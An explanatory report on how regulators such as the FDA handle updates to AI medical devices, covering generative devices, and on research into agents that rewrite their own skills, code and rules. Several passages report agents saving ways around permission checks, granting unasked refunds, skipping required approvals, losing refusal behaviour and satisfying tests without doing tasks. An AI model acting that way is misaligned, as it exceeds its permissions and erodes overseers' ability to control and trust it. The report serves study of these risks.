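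Sun and colleagues suggest that their method could be used for updates under predetermined change control plans. It would suit software whose inputs can be simulated realistically. For a model that reads chest scans, a simulator would have to reproduce the variety of real patients, and any errors in it would carry over into the test. Even in the drug example, the error rate rose to 5.8% in a few scenarios that the simulations had not covered.

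New cases also make it hard to tell whether the model or the test has changed. If a model scores 0.6 on last year's patients and its successor scores 0.8 on this year's, the successor may be better, or this year's patients may be easier to diagnose. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all at the FDA, propose also running the old model on the new patients to separate the two effects. If the old model scores 0.8 on them too, the update did not improve the score. They call the difference between the new and old models' scores on the new data "learning", and the old model's drop in score from the old data to the new "potential". "Retention" is the new model's average score on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones.

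These measures were tested on chest X-ray models in simulations where the mix of patients changed over four updates. In one simulation with two changes of population, the model scored best on the test set that was easiest for its predecessor, so the good result came more from the patients than from the update. The calculation needs no new patients, but the manufacturer must keep its old models and test sets. Reusing the old sets also brings back the risk of fitting models to them.

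Most guarantees in this field also assume that the patient population stays the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier approval policies control errors only under that condition. Balachandran found that when the data changed in sudden bursts, a procedure meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time was wrong 15.9% of the time. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases cut this to 6.5%, but left less data behind each decision.

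Feng, Emerson and Simon ran into the same problem in a simulation where the better of two versions could later become the worse one. Under their policy, the device's average sensitivity was about 69%, compared with 71% for a device that was never updated. They acknowledge that neither version of their policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They raise the possibility that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, while the manufacturer relies on automatic tests in between.

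## Are device regulators extending the plans to generative and agentic AI?

The FDA has asked the public whether it should extend the plans to generative and agentic AI, but has not decided. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The agency posed 26 questions and invited comments until October 19. Several of the questions concern changes after release, and the agency named predetermined change control plans as one way to manage them.

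The paper is not guidance or policy, and the FDA wrote that it was not proposing any change in how it regulates these devices. The agency also left open whether current law would allow everything it discussed. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later. If guidance on generative devices took as long as guidance on change control plans did, the final version would arrive in 2032. The FDA may move faster, because Congress has already authorized the plans.

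The FDA first raised generative AI with its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on November 20 and 21, 2024. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, noted that generative models may change rapidly and that their developers may not know everything about them. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a device industry trade group, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices.

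### Why the changes are hard to list

The intensive care monitor in the FDA's 2024 guidance performs one task, and two numbers describe how well it does so. Patients can ask an advice chatbot any question, and it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its manufacturer can also change it in more ways. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, lists the underlying model, the prompts (standing instructions to the model), the document retrieval method, the guardrails, the user interface and the logic that coordinates the parts.

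A manufacturer can describe in advance what it hopes to gain by retraining the monitor on more data, but it can hardly list every rewording of a prompt it might try over the next two years, or predict which answers each one will affect. According to Hall Render, the FDA accepts that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in a plan.

The FDA's treatment of prompts also matters for agents, because a skill is much like a prompt. If a new prompt can be a modification of a device, so can a skill that a medical agent has rewritten for itself. Reaching the same conclusion under the EU AI Act takes several steps of interpretation.

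### A grid for risk

The FDA proposed a grid to help decide how much evidence a device needs. One axis is how independently the software acts. It may give information, direct someone toward an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. The other is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high.

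A generative device's position on the grid can change without an update. A conversation may begin with general facts about diabetes and end with an instruction to take more insulin. The FDA would therefore judge realistic conversations from start to finish, and it would not treat an instruction as information just because the device added "talk to your doctor." CERRE's example of an office assistant that drifts into comparing job applicants shows the same kind of change.

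Business groups generally like the grid but object to its vagueness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might place similar devices in different squares. The Chamber also fears that a small difference in placement could bring a much heavier burden, so that companies would design devices with the boundaries in mind instead of the risks. The FDA could reply that any threshold has this effect, including the existing threshold for requiring a new submission. Covington complains that the agency has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

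### Testing the whole device again

For review before sale, the FDA is considering an approach modeled loosely on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test the finished device, not just the language model inside it, on a set of benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements, from which a manufacturer would choose according to the device's intended use and risk. They include recognizing an emergency, staying within scope when a user pushes the device to go beyond it, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and giving reliable answers when a question is reworded. The manufacturer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by using past patients' records or by running the device in a clinic with its outputs hidden from staff (shadow deployment). Some devices would also need a prospective clinical study.

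The results would then serve as a baseline. After changing the model, a prompt, the retrieval method or a guardrail, the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks on the device, which the FDA calls re-benchmarking, to check whether safety or effectiveness had declined.

Re-benchmarking tests the device's whole range of abilities whatever the manufacturer has changed, while the tests in a change plan are ones the manufacturer assigns to particular changes. Re-benchmarking could therefore catch damage from a change that nobody had thought to list. It suits prompt edits well, because an edit meant to shorten answers may also make the device less likely to mention a dangerous drug interaction. But it can find only the kinds of failure that its benchmarks cover.

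It also runs into the statistical problems of repeated testing. A new version that is as good as the old one may fail by chance if it has to pass on all ten elements, and a manufacturer that runs the same benchmarks after every prompt edit will end up tuning the device to them. The FDA recognized related weaknesses in public benchmarks, such as contamination, where the test questions have already appeared in a model's training data. It is considering whether independent organizations could maintain the data sets and run some of the tests, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That would help most if the organization told the developer little more than whether the device had passed.

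A manufacturer could combine the two methods by writing re-benchmarking into a change plan. The plan would name broad kinds of change, such as revised prompts, and the FDA would agree in advance on the benchmarks and the scores a new version must reach. At the 2024 committee meeting, an Innolitics speaker similarly described plans as software development in which "you're getting your tests pre-approved". ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also asked for change plans in its comments (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

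Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist who writes for the FDA Law Blog, thinks the FDA has skipped a step. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), she points out that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the written requirements that a manufacturer sets before it builds a device. For the intensive care monitor, one such requirement might be that the software detect at least 90% of onsets. The FDA acknowledges that generative devices give varied outputs and may keep changing, but it does not explain how a manufacturer should write requirements for them.

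For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. A manufacturer could grade answers this way, but it would still have to decide which questions matter and how many poor answers are too many. Lenz's objection is especially serious for change plans because a manufacturer applying a plan by itself needs a threshold set in advance, whereas the FDA can review a new device as a whole and form a judgment.

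The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency", which it thinks suggests human-like general ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to escalate. The two positions may be close, since several of the FDA's ten elements are tasks of this kind and manufacturers would choose among them based on intended use. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

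### Which changes need the FDA at all?

In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes a manufacturer could handle within its own quality system. Arnold & Porter describes options ranging from a record in the company's files to FDA authorization before the change goes live. A change plan lies between these because the FDA reviews the method but not each result.

Under the current rule for 510(k) devices, a manufacturer must file with the FDA if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a hypothetical assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines, correcting a spelling mistake in the greeting surely needs only a record in the company's files. Rewriting the instruction that tells it when to send a patient to an emergency department probably needs review. An edit that shortens the prompt to save money is harder to classify. It has no medical purpose, but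 it might alter medical answers, and the manufacturer cannot tell by reading it. Rerunning the benchmarks would provide some evidence, but the company would then be judging whether its own test results require it to contact the FDA.

Lenz notes that the quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, but that a generative device may change continuously or lose performance without any distinct modification. A quality system may therefore also fail to respond to these problems, and she thinks the FDA may have to update the rules.

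### When the supplier changes the model

Many generative devices depend on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that one company develops and others build into their products. The developer may update the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. In Question 24, the FDA asks how a device manufacturer should detect such updates and evaluate their effect on safety.

These updates fit badly into a change plan, which relies on the manufacturer deciding when a new version reaches patients. If the supplier updates a model that the device calls over the internet, patients may receive the new version before the manufacturer knows it exists.

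Innolitics has suggested running a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced updates. These tests are easy to run when software can grade the answers. But if each night's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the manufacturer will investigate about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss smaller changes. Even a perfect test would not protect patients who used the device between an update and the next test.

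Version pinning, which Innolitics also recommends, is a better protection. The device keeps using one version of the model until the manufacturer chooses to switch. A supplier's update then becomes a planned change, and the manufacturer can test the new version before release. But this works only as long as the supplier keeps the old version available. If the supplier retires it and the replacement fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer cannot follow the usual rule of keeping the old version in use. It would have to find another model in time or withdraw the device.

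The FDA also suggested that suppliers could give it information directly, in a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File." The file would describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. A device manufacturer could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to prove its own device safe and effective.

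Such files would be voluntary, and the FDA concedes that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company with hundreds of millions of ordinary users may see little reason to document its model for a few device manufacturers. The FDA's question about how to make the files useful may therefore be harder to answer than what to put in them.

Clinicians want technology companies to be responsible for generative devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups argued in their comments that the makers of these devices are best equipped to evaluate them. They are right that a doctor has little chance of noticing that a model changed overnight. But a device manufacturer that rents its model may not notice either, so the demand would be more useful if it also covered the model's supplier.

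### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA also asked whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after release. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. The agency also asked whether other AI systems could do some of the supervision, though those systems would need to be evaluated too.

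Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, months before launch and before the company has earned anything, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells monitoring and testing services, so it would benefit from the change. Its argument is sound for frequent, visible failures but weaker for rare ones. If a chatbot misses one heart attack in every 10,000 conversations, clinicians who review a sample of 500 will probably not see that error.

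Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. An earlier guidance document already allowed data from after release to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Companies may not want to commit to the monitoring either. In comments on monitoring AI devices, AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" and preferred to rely on existing quality rules, MedTech Dive reported. Companies that resist firm duties to monitor cannot easily ask for a lighter review in exchange for monitoring.

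The trade would also affect later updates. The manufacturer would compare each new version with the original device, and a short study before sale would leave the original's performance uncertain. Fibresolve's ten-point margin came from the uncertainty in one modest study. A generative device with even less evidence could have a baseline so imprecise that a clearly worse version would pass.

ATA Action wants the FDA to compare devices with the care patients would really get without them, which in some rural areas means a wait of months or no care at all. That seems a fair test for authorizing a first version, but it would be a poor test for updates, because a device could get much worse and still be better than nothing.

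### After the comment period

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency has not turned them into policy. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would "inform the development of future guidance".

American and British regulators discussed rules better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston on October 20, 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The British speaker was Jessica Paulsen, now deputy director for AI and software at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). She is apparently the same official who answered questions about change plans in the FDA's 2025 webinar. She said in a government release before her talk that Britain was "moving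 from policy into practice" with its AI Airlock, a program in which the regulator tests its approach on AI devices (Newsroom America, *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*, 2026). That month the British government also accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, which favored regulating products throughout their whole life.

Neither country has announced a change plan designed for generative devices. The UK was one of the three countries that issued the 2023 principles for these plans, so it may well adapt the existing model, but for now the MHRA is aiming for a broad framework by 2030.

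### The language-model device already cleared

Accounts differ on whether any generative device has reached the market. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared UpDoc's device (K253281) on December 23, 2025, and calls it the first cleared agent to use a language model. Both could be true if UpDoc had not begun selling the device, but the clearance at least shows that the ordinary 510(k) route is open to such products.

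UpDoc's design limits what the language model can do. Innolitics describes a system in which the model talks with the patient and a deterministic protocol governs the medical decision, with a clinician supervising. The protocol always gives the same result for the same facts.

This division would simplify change control. The manufacturer could test each new version of the rules exhaustively, much as PathAI compares images pixel by pixel, and a new language model could not rewrite them. The model could still misunderstand a patient and pass the wrong facts to the rules, so the manufacturer would have to test how accurately each new model collects information. That is a much narrower task than testing medical judgment. Innolitics does not report whether UpDoc's clearance included a change plan, so the device is evidence for a way to contain a language model, but not yet for a way to update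 one.

### Agents in the discussion paper

The FDA treats agents as a separate topic within generative AI. Some health care agents, such as those that write clinical notes or coordinate appointments, may not be medical devices, but an agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action could be one. The agency proposed no special rules for agents, but it asked whether they need extra evaluation because they act over several steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to intervene.

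One of the ten benchmark elements applies only to agents. It covers whether an agent plans within its safety limits, recognizes when a tool returns an error, and stops for human approval before an irreversible action. A manufacturer could count these approvals when re-benchmarking, which would show whether a new version skipped the approval step, as the refund agent did after editing its skill.

An agent that edits its own skills would have to be tested after the edit and before it acted on it. The FDA treats change as an identifiable event, such as a manufacturer's update or a supplier's new model, after which somebody can run the benchmarks. Arnold & Porter's summary also mentions "ongoing model evolution" as a source of change, which comes closest to describing an agent that alters itself. But none of the summaries by Arnold & Porter, Hall Render and Covington reports that the FDA asked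 about agents that edit their own instructions. A manufacturer that wanted to sell such an agent would have to work out for itself which edits count as changes and how to stop the agent from using them until the tests were complete.

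## What do agents change when they rewrite their own skills, and how often does it go wrong?

An agent that maintains its own skills can produce a new version after every task, while a manufacturer with a change plan might release a few new versions of its device each year. Researchers have begun to count how many of these self-edits help and how many do damage, but mostly on simulated tasks and sometimes with small or older models, so the percentages will not carry over exactly to every agent.

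### The self-edit loop

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of the loop in *EvoGuard*. The agent attempts a task, such as heating an object in a text-based simulation of a house, using its current skill for that kind of task. A language model then receives the skill, a record of the agent's actions and the outcome, and rewrites the whole skill file. The file has four sections, which cover when to use the skill, the workflow, decision rules and how to recover from mistakes. A program checks that no section is missing or empty, but not whether the advice is good. In the simplest arrangement, the new file then replaces the old one, and the agent loads it for the next task of that kind. The language model's weights do not change.

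This loop is weak because it bases each rewrite on a single attempt. An agent that failed to find an object may add a rule that holds in only one room. After a success, it may add advice that had nothing to do with the result.

Most agents keep a library of skills instead of one file per kind of task. According to *Selm* (2026), an agent can add, revise, or delete skills, and raise or lower its confidence in them. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent's library grew from five skills to 41 after practicing on one set of questions and 235 after practicing on a broader academic set.

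Agents such as Claude Code and Codex use a common file format for skills. They first see only each skill's name and description, and they open the full instructions if the skill looks useful for the task. A small edit to a description can therefore stop the agent from opening a skill whose instructions are still correct.

### Four kinds of self-edit

An agent can edit its skills, its standing instructions (the text it reads at the start of every task), its memory or its surrounding code. These edits differ mainly in when they take effect.

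| What the agent edits | When the edit takes effect | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A skill | When the agent loads that skill | A coding agent saves a way around a permission check as a general repair method |
| Standing instructions | On every task | A rule that prevents one failure gets in the way of other work |
| Memory | When the agent retrieves the record | A customer service agent notices that refunds earn high ratings and starts offering them unasked |
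| Surrounding code | Whenever the agent runs | A change weakens the checks on later changes |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how safety can erode as systems improve themselves, compares two coding agents that come across the same unsafe workaround. The first uses it once and keeps no record. The second stores it as a skill, gets a high score for finishing the task and uses it again later. By then the skill may no longer mention the circumstances in which the workaround seemed acceptable, and deleting the original request would not remove the skill.

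Edits to the surrounding code can have the widest effects, and may even let an agent change which language model it runs on. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a switch can alter which requests the agent refuses and multiply its costs, while users still see the same interface. Makers of generative medical devices worry that a supplier might replace the model without telling them, and here the agent itself could do so.

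### From research projects to agents in use

Agents that save their own skills date back at least to Voyager (2023), which played the video game Minecraft and kept the programs it wrote for later use. In 2025 the Darwin Gödel Machine extended the idea to the agent's own code, producing modified versions of a coding agent, scoring them on benchmarks and keeping a collection of them to build on. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but it uses tests instead of proofs. According to *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine searched for improvements offline, before any deployment, and did not require a new version to keep succeeding at the specific tasks an earlier one had handled.

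A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, followed, as did Hyperagents, a 2026 system in which the agent can also edit the procedure that generates its edits.

By 2026 people were using self-editing agents outside the laboratory. Razzhigaev and colleagues list two, Hermes Agent from Nous Research and OpenClaw, that can change their own prompts, skills and workflows but not their core code. They describe neither as having a reviewed approval step for its changes, but both agents compete with the researchers' own system.

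That system, Ouroboros, can rewrite almost all of itself. The best-documented copy, called Hope, has talked with the public since February 2026 by web chat, Telegram, email and other channels. When people pointed out that it sometimes sent duplicate messages, Hope traced the fault and changed its own code to block them. Users can suggest changes, but Hope chooses which to pursue.

The software first runs automatic checks on a proposed change and records a digital fingerprint of it. Several language models then review the proposal against a written constitution, a set of principles that is always in the agent's context. If the proposal changes after the review, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software rejects it. Ordinary edits cannot alter the constitution or the files that govern the review, although the owner can choose a mode that lets the agent edit protected files if the reviewers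 agree. The agent cannot control the spending limit or the emergency stop. A separate supervisor program handles the stop command before the agent can respond to it.

By August 6, 2026, Hope had run for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to itself, nearly seven a day. It had submitted 1,522 self-edits for review, and the reviewers had blocked 63.5% of the recent ones. If every change passed review, the block rate must have been lower earlier, since blocking 63.5% of all the submissions would have left only about 560 approvals. A high block rate could mean that the reviewers are strict or that many of Hope's proposals are poor.

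Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted changes made Hope better. Ouroboros scored highly on several benchmarks, including 87% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2.1, but those scores come from frozen copies with self-editing turned off. The reviewers are language models that read changes without measuring their effect on Hope's work, and they may miss the same problems the agent misses.

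### Self-written skills against human-written ones

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how skills affect agents' performance on 87 realistic tasks in areas such as science, finance and software. A program scores each result as a pass or a fail. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task. Its pass rate was then 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills, while the human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

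Some agents wrote skills that they then failed to find. Others spent effort on writing skills when they needed that effort for the task, or followed skills that were wrong but written with confidence. The size of the loss is uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark.

The agents in that experiment wrote their skills before they had any experience of the task. Agents do much better if they can try a skill, see what fails and revise it. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) let an agent test up to four revisions of each skill, with a separate reviewer to reject changes that were unusable or had no real content. On 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, the agent passed 45.5% with no skill, 42.9% with skills it wrote in one go, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with skills it had tested and revised.

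Although the tested skills did better than the human ones on average, the results varied by field. They did better in mathematics and media production but worse in cybersecurity (51.4% against 68.6%) and natural science (57.1% against 67.1%). The method works only where a program can score the result. Part of the gain came from letting the agent revise its own instructions for revising skills; without that, the pass rate was 55.9%. The researchers kept the scoring out of the agent's reach, so it could not raise its results by changing how it was graded.

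Revision may also help with skills that people have already published. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 searched a large collection for relevant skills and refined them, which raised its pass rate on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench from 57.7% to 65.5%. These figures do not separate the benefit of refining the skills from that of finding them.

### What a model drops when it rewrites an expert's skill

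Agents often rewrite skills without testing them, for example to shorten them or adapt them to a new project. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to find problems in expert skills and improve them, 30 times in a row, with no tasks or results to learn from. Each model then used the skills it had rewritten. Every model ended up with a lower pass rate on SkillsBench. The average was 7.1 points below the starting level after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty.

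The results were similar on 1,100 questions that ask for a medical calculation from a patient's notes. Accuracy fell from 89.7% with the original skills to 78.7% after thirty rewrites, below the 81.1% the models scored without any skill.

To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version, then checked which of the expert's points appeared in them. After thirty rewrites, the expert's skill still contained 84.2% of the points that appeared in all ten, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. The models were replacing the expert's knowledge with what they would have written anyway. Restoring the lost points that only the expert had supplied recovered most of the lost pass rate.

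This is worrying for skills that contain a company's own rules. A model might not write on its own that a manager must approve refunds above a certain sum, so that requirement could be among the first things to disappear. Guo and colleagues did not test safety rules separately, but an agent could drop the requirement over a few rounds of tidying without any bad intention.

### How many edits help

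Agents rewrite skills better after doing real tasks than without that experience, but the results are still mixed. Wang and colleagues scored 1,137 rewritten skills on a separate set of household tasks. Half were better than the version they replaced, 42.2% were worse and 7.7% scored the same. A stronger model trained to write good skills still produced a worse version 40.0% of the time.

Some of these apparent gains and losses must be due to chance, because the test sets were limited and an edit with no effect would score higher about as often as lower. Large changes are a better guide to real effects. About 11% of the rewrites gained at least ten points, and about 8% lost at least ten.

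Accepting every rewrite still beat having no skill on the household tasks, with average success of 45.5% against 36.7%. But on simulated science experiments, it did slightly worse than having no skill (9.4% against 10.2%).

Wang and colleagues then trained a small model to compare the old and new versions of a skill and keep the better one. It accepted only about 43% of the rewrites, and average success on the household tasks rose to 56.5%. When choosing between a skill and its direct rewrite, the model picked the better one 86.3% of the time, up from 58.1% before training. Given the score before training, asking an agent whether its own edit is an improvement may be of little use, though a larger model may do better.

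Overall success can also rise while success at one kind of task falls sharply. With the largest of the three models tested on the household tasks, accepting every rewrite raised overall success on one test set from 58.2% to 61.2%, but success at heating objects fell from 50.7% to 15.9%.

### Fixing one failure and causing another

Tayebati and colleagues looked for this kind of damage in each edit. Their agents operated apps, worked at a command line, or served customers of a simulated airline or shop. When an agent's scores stalled or dropped, software outside the agent notified it. The agent then looked at what had gone wrong and wrote itself a rule, which might be to check the file path before deleting anything.

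A separate program, which the agent could not edit, decided whether to keep the rule. Where possible, it replayed up to three earlier sessions that had failed in a similar way and up to two that had gone well in some respect (the protected cases). Scores ran from 0 to 1. The rule had to raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions, and no score could fall by 0.05 or more in any session.

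Over 16 runs with four models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules, or roughly four for every ten task attempts. The program kept 1,244 and discarded 1,062. It based 383 of the rejections on replays of old sessions. In 211 of these (55%), the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but worsened a session that used to go well.

The 55% is a share of rejected rules, so it overstates the risk from a typical edit. About 630 rules fixed their original failure. The program accepted about 420 of them after a replay, and the other third caused damage elsewhere. A developer who checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have kept the damaging rules too.

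The true rate could be higher or lower. The program checked at most two protected cases for each rule, so it will have missed some damage. But it also treated a single bad replay as evidence against the rule, and an agent may do worse on a second attempt by chance. Five replayed sessions are too few to tell a real loss from chance. Agents also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task properly, so a higher score doesn't prove that an edit helped.

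On the command-line tasks, replay was impractical because the program would have had to rebuild the whole working environment each time. The program instead used a weaker test, checking whether the same kind of failure became less common over the next three sessions, and it had no protected cases to check. All 70 rules that agents proposed on those tasks passed.

The new rules were also in force while the program was still testing them, which a change plan would not allow for a device.

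Agents with the full system completed slightly more of their work in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were clearly larger than chance would explain. In the largest comparison, the average completion score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. Each attempt also took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not run the system with the gate turned off, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from rejecting bad rules and how much from writing rules at all.

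### When good edits add up badly

Edits that each pass their own tests can still do harm together. In one of Tayebati and colleagues' runs, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna at first slightly outperformed the same agent without rules, but it gradually lost its lead and fell behind as its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The program had approved each rule and periodically retested the whole set on stored cases, but it looked for drops of at least 0.05. The decline was smaller than that and spread over many tasks.

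The researchers suggest that the rules may have contradicted one another or that the agent had too much text to pay attention to. Another model went from 10 to 47 rules on the same tasks and kept its advantage, so accumulating rules does not always cause a decline.

Nobody can test every combination of seventy rules that may each be present or absent. There are more than a billion trillion, compared with 32 for a device plan with five changes. The rules also are not independent, because each one changes what the agent does next, which affects the failures it encounters and the rules it writes later. If the program had kept one early rule that it rejected, the agent might have written a quite different set.

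New skills can also crowd out old ones. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026), agents solved one kind of mathematics problem after another and saved skills in a library of limited size. When the library was full, the software deleted the skills the agent had used least. The agents gradually lost skills for the earlier kinds of problem, and their algebra results got worse without any bad edits to the algebra skills.

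Skills that once helped an agent can also interfere with its work later, most often by holding it to a rigid procedure, according to *SkillForge* (2026). *Skill-V* (2026) criticizes self-editing systems for tending to respond to a failure by adding a new skill and seldom rechecking the old ones. A test that covers only new edits would miss both problems.

### Losing safe behavior

An agent can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even if it practices only on harmless work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of ordinary software repairs and let it save the strategies that had worked. When they then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 99.4% of the requests without those strategies in view and 54.4% with them. The experiment does not show whether the content of the strategies caused the drop or whether any long text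 about completing coding tasks would have had the same effect.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer service agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its results collapsed. In the preceding rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. A regulator who checked at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The study used one model and ten test questions, so the timing means little, but it shows how a single experience can change an agent's behavior.

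Agents can also act unsafely when they reuse tools they wrote themselves. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues had agents create a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task with a security trap, such as an archive file built to overwrite something outside its folder. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In about half of these, the tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks the new task needed. Testing each tool once, when the agent wrote it, would have caught only the flawed tools.

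Simple warnings helped somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its saved strategies as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of the harmful requests, still far below its original refusal rate.

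## Can an agent's permitted self-edits be declared in advance?

A change control plan for an agent would begin, like a device plan, with a Description of Modifications, which would list the changes the agent may make to itself without asking. If the agent has a narrow job and software outside the agent enforces the limits, a company can declare which kinds of edit it will accept and which effects no edit may have, although it can't list the exact edits in advance. Some limits are much easier to enforce than others. A payment program can stop an agent from refunding more than $100, but no program can reliably tell from an edited skill that the agent has become easier to fool.

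### The case against declaring edits

Prompt changes to a generative device are already hard to list in advance. An agent's edits to its own skills are harder to list because it writes them in ordinary language or code, which sets no natural limit on what they can be, and because each edit depends on what went wrong in the agent's last task.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a refund skill contains the line "Ask a manager before refunding more than $100." If the agent changes "Ask" to "Tell", it will inform the manager and pay without waiting for approval. Reorganizing the rest of the file would be a much larger edit, but it could leave every decision the same.

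General-purpose agents raise a further problem because the FDA judges planned changes against a device's intended use. An assistant that books flights and edits contracts has such a broad intended use that almost any new skill would seem to fit it.

Finally, the system being approved designs its own changes. A device manufacturer designs and tests each change, and answers to the FDA if it departs from its plan. Nobody can fine an agent or inspect its quality system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a company grants access to an agent in one configuration, and the agent may have a different configuration but the same access by its next action. A coding agent that installs a software package, for example, gains every ability the package has.

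### Declaring kinds of edit and their effects

The objection that an agent's skill edits are open-ended text is weaker than it seems, because a plan to retrain a model doesn't specify the new weights in advance either. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) groups the modifications that a device plan may include into broad kinds. An agent's owner could likewise declare the kinds of edit the agent may make, as a provider probably could under the EU AI Act.

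A declaration of permitted self-edits still has to account for small edits that have large effects. For permissions, the owner can compare what the agent is able to do before and after an edit, regardless of the wording. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls a change "authority-material" only if this comparison shows a difference. An agent could then rewrite its greeting every day without involving anyone, but an edit that gave it access to another database would count as material.

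*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a model in which a policy change that extends what agents may do needs two people's signatures beforehand, while a change that restricts them takes effect at once, because a refusal creates no new security risk. That is sound for security, but an agent can also fail people by doing less. A refund agent that began to reject every claim without a photograph would comply with any rule against wider permissions, but honest customers without one would lose money.

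Comparing permissions is also difficult. *SchemaCaps* (2026) studied tools that change after a user has approved them for an agent. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Across 604 releases from 39 public servers, 412 of the 580 updates that were compatible with the previous version widened the inputs that the tool would accept. Software that checks only for compatibility accepts such updates without alerting the user. A rule that asks the user again when the inputs widen would have required 645 new approvals, compared with 1,197 for a rule that asks whenever the input format changes. The narrower rule is easy to get wrong, since an earlier version missed 27 widening changes in a test. Neither rule can detect a change in a tool's behavior if its input format stays the same.

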